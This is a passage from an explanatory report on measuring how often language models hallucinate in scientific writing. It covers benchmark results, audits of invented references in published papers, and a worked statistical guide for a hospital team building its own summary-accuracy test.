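| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.1 | – | 85.9 | – |

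General test scores would not have predicted these numbers. The GPT-5 family's hallucination rate on LongFact, the general test used with SAFE, is as low as about 1% without web search. But the two tests define hallucination differently. A claim passes LongFact if any source can be found for it, while *HalluHard* requires the cited source to support it. A true sentence about survival analysis that cites the wrong paper would pass LongFact and fail *HalluHard*. The 84% therefore measures how often claims are badly supported, not how often they are false.

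Search made invented sources much less common, but unsupported content remained common. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share with unsupported content fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude.

Claude's advantage with search may come partly from the sources it chose. It cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which models often couldn't open from the links they found. Encyclopedias are usually less useful to scientists as citations, even if they are easier to match.

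The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates annotated just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content, and the judge agreed with them on 97.0% and 87.9%. An error of this size can't explain an 84% failure rate, but it could change the ranking of models whose scores differ by only a few points.

Early mistakes also carried over to later turns, which single-question tests can't detect. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation.

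In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models often declined to describe papers and artworks that didn't exist, but they were more likely to guess about real ones that were obscure, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Some general tests of abstention use only invented items, so they could make a model look more cautious than it will be about specialist literature.

### Invented references in published papers

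References are the easiest scientific claims to check in real use, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. Three audits have looked for invented references.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. A program compared the titles of cited works with databases and flagged 2,950 papers with doubtful references, which Sakai and colleagues then checked by hand. They found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. These counts are lower bounds, because the program considered only references that mentioned certain conferences or preprints.

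Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for fabricated references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of 111 million references in four archives matched no known title. They then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT, when unmatched references were mostly formatting errors or obscure works.

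| Audit | Material | What the rate counts | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Language-processing conferences | Papers with an invented reference | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers | Papers with an invented reference | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Biomedical papers | References | 0 (pre-ChatGPT baseline) | 0.27% (August 2025) |
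| Zhao and colleagues | Social science, law and humanities preprints | References | 0 (pre-ChatGPT baseline) | 1.91% (August 2025) |

All three found a steep rise, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers in PubMed Central, a large open archive, gained 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone. The Decoder reports that Topaz's team identified only 4,046 in the same archive, in papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Topaz's team counted only references it had classified one by one as fabricated, and it probably missed many. Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole excess of unmatched references to language models, so anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate.

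Language models are very likely the main cause of the rise in invented references. Fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The cause is less certain for any single paper because, as Sakai and colleagues point out, an author can copy a faulty entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model.

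Most invented references get past preprint moderators and journals. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% pass moderation at one large preprint server. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in journals, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

These rates are far below those in benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models invented 19.9% to 91.4% of the references they generated, and even with search, 6% to 7% of claims in *HalluHard*'s research answers had a bad reference. Authors find most references without a model and presumably remove some of the invented ones, so the published rate depends on people as well as models. A benchmark can show that models invent references without predicting how often those references will be published. A short-answer test such as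 SimpleQA doesn't show either, because it doesn't require references.

### Everyday prompts and overgeneralised summaries

Developers publish much lower error rates for realistic use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model from late 2025, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations and used an AI grader that could search the web. According to Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. CCStartup (2026) gives a rate of 5.8% with browsing and 10.9% without it. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so its current rates may well be lower.

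With search on, the same model failed on 52.6% of claims in *HalluHard*'s research questions, more than 60 times the 0.8% in OpenAI's test. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. OpenAI's prompts reflect what ordinary users ask, much of which is easy or well documented, and its grader looked for incorrect claims. *HalluHard* uses difficult subjects and also counts claims that the cited source doesn't support. The error rate a scientist sees will lie between the two, depending on how specialised the questions are and whether the citations matter.

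Developers' numbers are also hard to compare with each other. Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 include a score of 91.8%, according to CCStartup, on a test of prompts that refer to missing context, such as a file the user forgot to attach. The score is useful to people who ask for summaries of attached papers, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes factual errors.

These rates are poor measures of the overgeneralisation described earlier, which was common in some models' research summaries. A statement such as "the drug reduces pain" might pass a web-based check because many pages say the same thing, even if the trial included only a few dozen adults. SciFactCheck's overclaim measures would also miss it, because they are based on how confident the wording or the model is, not on whether the evidence justifies the claim. A model could therefore have a very low measured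 error rate and still mislead readers about what a study found.

### Whether rankings carry over to science

The most direct evidence would come from running many models on both a general test and an expert-labelled science test, then correlating the scores. Each of SciFactCheck, FActBench and HalluHard reports how models performed on its own material, but doesn't compare those results with the same models' scores on a general test such as SimpleQA.

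*HalluHard* allows a related comparison because it tested every model on several subjects under the same rules. Across the 15 model versions tested without search, rankings on legal and research questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.95, so the models that did best on law were nearly always the best on research too. The correlation between rankings on programming and research questions was 0.79.

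This is good evidence that rankings carry over between subjects when the task stays the same, but it probably overstates the effect, because the 15 versions differ widely in size and ability. The same judge grades the answers to both the legal and research questions, and its biases would also raise the correlation.

Changing the task affects model rankings far more. The same FACTS models ranked very differently when they answered from memory, from a document or with search. In *HalluHard*, GPT-5.2-thinking beat Claude Opus 4.5 on research questions by almost 9 points without search but lost by 23 with it. Someone choosing a model to write literature reviews with search would learn more from a legal test with search and citations than from a science quiz without them.

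Even when a general test ranks models in the right order for scientific writing, its scores can't be used directly as estimates of their scientific accuracy. GPT-5.2-thinking, for example, failed on 33.5% of legal claims and 75.3% of research claims, with the same judge and instructions.

Comparing scores from separate benchmarks doesn't answer this question. Five models appear in both the FACTS results and *HalluHard*. Their ranks for recalling facts and for answering research questions without search have a correlation between 0.5 and 0.6, depending on which version of GPT-5 is used. With only five models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to almost perfect.

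Without a direct study, a high general score is weak evidence that a model writes accurately about science, though the two skills may still be related. A convincing study would need at least ten or so models of similar strength from different developers, since those are the models people choose between. It would also need labels from specialists who agree with each other much more often than SciFactCheck's annotators did. Otherwise, a low correlation between general and scientific scores could mean either that general skill doesn't transfer to science or that the labels are too unreliable to show that it does.

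## Designing a test for a particular scientific use

A general score seldom shows how often a model will be wrong in a particular job, so anyone who needs to know has to test the model on that job. For example, a hospital team might want a model to write one-page summaries of trial reports for its doctors. The team might also be considering a detector to flag errors before anyone reads the summaries.

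Most published benchmarks are poor templates for such a test. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They did not test whether benchmarks that follow their design recommendations predict real performance better, so the recommendations rest on expert judgement. But most are ordinary good practice that a small team can follow.

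### From the job to a labelled sample

1. Name the harmful errors. These are mistakes that could change a patient's treatment, such as a reversed result, a wrong dose or effect size, a missing serious side effect, or a missing patient group. Each needs a written definition with examples.
2. Define the unit. Single claims, with all their conditions, show what went wrong. But doctors read whole summaries, and checking claims can't reveal a side effect that the summary leaves out. The main result should therefore be the share of summaries with at least one harmful error. To catch omissions, the experts list what each summary must contain before they read it.
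3. Choose the source of truth. Here it is the full trial report, including its tables, so the labels record faithfulness. The team checks separately for corrections and retractions.
4. Sample real tasks. The team draws reports at random from those it handled in the past year. Bean and colleagues warn against convenient collections, such as a mathematics exam without calculators, whose numbers suit easy arithmetic. Famous trials may be similarly easy, because models have seen many discussions of them. The prompt, file format and settings should match those in daily use.
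5. Collect natural errors. The team runs the model on every sampled report and labels what it writes. Only these errors count towards the model's error rate.
6. Add synthetic errors only for rare types. If the model reverses a result only once or twice, the team can't tell whether the detector catches reversals. It can plant 50 in correct summaries, make harmless edits to others, and report the detector's results on them separately.
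7. Label with two experts. They work independently, without knowing which model wrote a summary or what the detector flagged, and a third expert settles disagreements.
8. Run the controls. The detector should do better than simple rules based on length, wording and word overlap.
9. Report by error type, with the uncertainty for each.

The team should also set a pass mark before it sees any results. Suppose it wants good evidence that fewer than 5% of summaries contain a harmful error. With 200 summaries, it can accept at most four with such an error. A model with a true error rate of 5% would pass only 2.6% of the time, but raising the limit to five would increase that to 6.2%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass 95% of the time, but one with a rate of 2% would pass only 63% of the time, so the team may want a larger sample.

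The table gives hypothetical results for 200 summaries.

| Harmful error | Summaries with the error | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed result | 0 | 0–1.9% |
| Wrong dose or effect size | 2 | 0.3–3.6% |
| Missing serious side effect | 1 | 0.1–2.8% |
| Missing patient group | 14 | 4.2–11.4% |

One summary has two kinds of error, so 16 of the 200 (8%) contain at least one error, and the model fails. Since 14 of the 16 omit the patient group, the team could change the prompt to require the patient group with every result. The team would then have to test the revised prompt on new reports, because it was designed around errors in the old ones.

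### Sample size and claims from the same document

To study errors in more detail, the team might also label single claims. If n independent claims have an error rate of p, the standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary between samples, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% range is p ± 1.96 × SE. For a 10% error rate in 400 claims, SE is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015. The uncertainty is therefore 2.9 percentage points either way, giving a range of about 7% to 13%.

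Claims from the same summary are seldom independent. If the model confuses the treatment group with the control group, for instance, several sentences will be wrong together. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error, which takes account of how scores within a group vary together. If every summary contributes m claims and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same summary, his formula simplifies to

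SE_clustered = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

When ρ is 0, the claims are unrelated and no adjustment is needed. When ρ is 1, all the claims in a summary are right or wrong together, so each summary counts as one observation. The table shows the effect on 400 claims with a 10% error rate when ρ is 0.2.

| Summaries | Claims from each | Equivalent number of independent claims | Uncertainty either way |
|---|---|---|---|
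| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 2 | 333 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 250 | 3.7 points |
| 40 | 10 | 143 | 4.9 points |
| 20 | 20 | 83 | 6.4 points |

The difference can be larger in practice. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. It is therefore better to label a few claims from each of many reports, although the experts will have more to read. Running the model again on the same reports helps less than adding reports. In Miller's worked example, a second answer to every question cuts the variance by a third, whereas doubling the number of questions halves it.

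A team comparing two models should have both summarise the same reports. Suppose model A makes harmful errors in 24 of 200 summaries and model B in 14. Treated as separate samples, these results give a difference of 5 percentage points with an uncertainty of 5.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But suppose 10 of the reports caused errors in both models, so that A alone failed on 14 and B alone on 4. Analysing the differences report by report then reduces the uncertainty to 4.1 points, and the result is reasonable evidence that B is better. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does both clustered and paired calculations.

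All these ranges treat the tested reports as a sample of the ones the hospital will receive in future. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the wider population "generalized accuracy" and distinguishes it from accuracy on one fixed set of questions. The range for a fixed set is narrower, so two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on new questions of the same kind.

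### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Experts can't label thousands of claims, so the team may use an LLM judge for most of them. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a judge that is good at spotting changed numbers may be poor at detecting that a side effect has been left out.

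Suppose the judge flags 20% of 5,000 claims as false. On claims that experts have labelled, its sensitivity (another name for recall) is 0.8, and its specificity, the share of true claims that it accepts, is 0.9. If θ is the true error rate, the share it flags is

flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70 ≈ 14%

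In 1,000 claims, about 143 would be false, and the judge would flag 114 of them. It would also flag 86 of the 857 true claims, for a total of 200 flagged claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the same formula to the share of correct answers, so anyone using its code to count errors needs to swap sensitivity and specificity first.

The correction assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new claims as on the ones experts labelled. When errors are uncommon, a small change in specificity has a large effect on the estimate. If the true specificity were 0.85 instead of 0.90, the estimate would fall from 14% to 8%, and at 0.80 it would be zero.

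Correcting a judge's verdicts on one model with error rates measured on another model's answers can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which Gemma 3's accuracy on biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% range that excluded zero. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one, was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring this value for each model would have revealed the problem before anyone applied the correction.

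### Combining expert and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the judge's labels without estimating its sensitivity and specificity. Experts label a small random sample, and the difference between their error rate and the judge's on that sample corrects the judge's rate on the rest:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − experts' rate on the sample)

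Suppose experts label 300 claims and find 15% false, while the judge flags 21% of the same claims and 20% of the 5,000 others. The estimated share of false claims is then 20 − (21 − 15) = 14%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, it equals the ordinary PPI estimate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the λ that gives the smallest variance. For this judge, that λ is about 0.5, and the estimate becomes 15 + 0.5 × (20 − 21) = 14.5%.

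The table applies the published variance formulas to the judge in the example, assuming independent claims and a true error rate of 14.3%.

| Method | Average estimate | Uncertainty either way |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 5,000 claims | 20% | 1.1 points |
| Experts alone, 300 claims | 14.3% | 4.0 points |
| Both, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | 14.3% | 5.4 points |
| Both, with PPI | 14.3% | 3.9 points |
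| Both, with PPI++ | 14.3% | 3.2 points |

The judge alone gives a precise but wrong answer. Correcting for its sensitivity and specificity removes the bias, but the result is less precise than a plain average of the 300 expert labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compared seven real judges on chatbot answers that people had voted on, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. In the team's case, PPI++ does better, giving an estimate as precise as the average of about 460 expert labels.

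The number of labels a judge saves depends on its correlation with the experts. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) show in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that when two systems are compared, the share saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a correlation of 0.6 would save about 36% of the labels. Percentage agreement can be a very misleading guide to this saving. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of chatbot comparisons, but the correlation was only 0.18, which by the same rule would save about 3% of the labels.

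PPI requires the expert-labelled claims to be a random sample of all the claims. If the team had deliberately chosen a sample with half the claims false, experts would find 50% false and the judge would flag 45%. PPI would then estimate 20 − (45 − 50) = 25%, far above the true rate. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity would still give 14%, as long as both were the same in the sample as in the full set, so this correction is the better choice for a sample enriched with errors. Experts also shouldn't pick claims as they go, because most PPI methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

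A judge may be no help in deciding whether a model meets a strict limit on errors. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge is as accurate on whole summaries as on claims, and 10 of 200 expert-labelled summaries contain a harmful error. Under the paper's formula, a model is shown to have an error rate below 5% only if the judge flags fewer than 9.9% of 5,000 summaries. But this judge flags 10% of faultless summaries, so even a perfect model would have about an even chance of passing. A perfect model would always pass if the test used the experts' labels alone.

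### Testing transfer directly

Once the team has labelled its own sample, it can check whether a public benchmark would have given the same answer. The benchmark should use a similar task. FACTS Grounding, for example, tests writing from a supplied document. The team runs the same model versions on both tests, since a leaderboard may list results from an older version or different settings. The results below are hypothetical.

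| Model | Public benchmark, answers failed | Local test, summaries with a harmful error (of 200) | Uncertainty in the local rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 5% | 3.0 points |
| B | 26% | 9% | 4.0 points |
| C | 30% | 7% | 3.5 points |
| D | 33% | 12% | 4.5 points |
| E | 41% | 11% | 4.3 points |
| F | 50% | 18% | 5.3 points |

Thirteen of the 15 pairs of models are in the same order on both tests, so Kendall's τ is (13 − 2) / 15 = 0.73. Unrelated rankings of six models would agree at least this closely only about 3% of the time. The models in the two reversed pairs (B and C, D and E) differ by only one or two points on the local test, so chance could explain both reversals.

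Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, treat a τ above 0.7 between two benchmarks as high and one below 0.4 as low. These cutoffs are conventions. The study's 11 models vary widely in size, so a shortlist of similar models would probably produce a lower τ even if the public benchmark were equally good.

The team can use the bootstrap to see how much of any disagreement between the local and public rankings is noise. The team draws 200 reports at random from its own 200, allowing repeats, ranks the models again, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. If these rankings often differ, the local sample is too small to show whether the public ranking is wrong. Resampling the public questions as well gives a range for τ that reflects the uncertainty in both tests.

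Error rates need a separate comparison. In the example, the public rate is between 2.8 and 4.8 times the local one, so no single conversion works well. If the team had predicted each model's local error rate from the average ratio for the other five, it would have predicted 7.3% for A instead of 5%, and 13.5% for F instead of 18%. The public benchmark identified the best model but couldn't have shown whether it was good enough. A made ten errors in the local test, well above the limit of four.

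The same method works for detectors, except that the team should compare recall and false positive rates, since precision depends on how common errors are.

### Signs that the test has failed

Bean and colleagues recommend reading the errors to see whether they reflect the ability the test was meant to measure. For the trial summaries, several patterns of error would be reasons to change the test.

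| Sign | Likely cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The experts often disagree about one type of error | Its definition is unclear | Add examples to the definition and relabel that type |
| Many of the errors are harmless, such as rounding 12.04% to 12% | The rules count differences that don't matter to doctors | Narrow the definition and recount |
| Resampling the reports often changes which model is best | The sample is too small, or the models are equally good | Add reports, or choose by cost |
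| The judge is much less accurate on one model's summaries | It reacts to that model's style or to the kind of error it makes | Measure its accuracy for each model, or use only expert labels |
| A model does much better on old reports than on those published after its training | It remembers the old trials | Use only new reports |
| Doctors find errors that fit none of the categories | The original list was incomplete | Add a category and recheck the labelled summaries |

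If the models make too few errors to tell them apart, the team can build a separate, harder test from the reports the models got wrong, but it shouldn't use the error rate on that test as an estimate for everyday work.

A new model version, a new prompt or a different mix of reports can change the error rate after the model has passed. An expert could check 20 randomly chosen summaries a month to watch for this, but a sample that small would reveal only large changes. Even after five months without a harmful error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.
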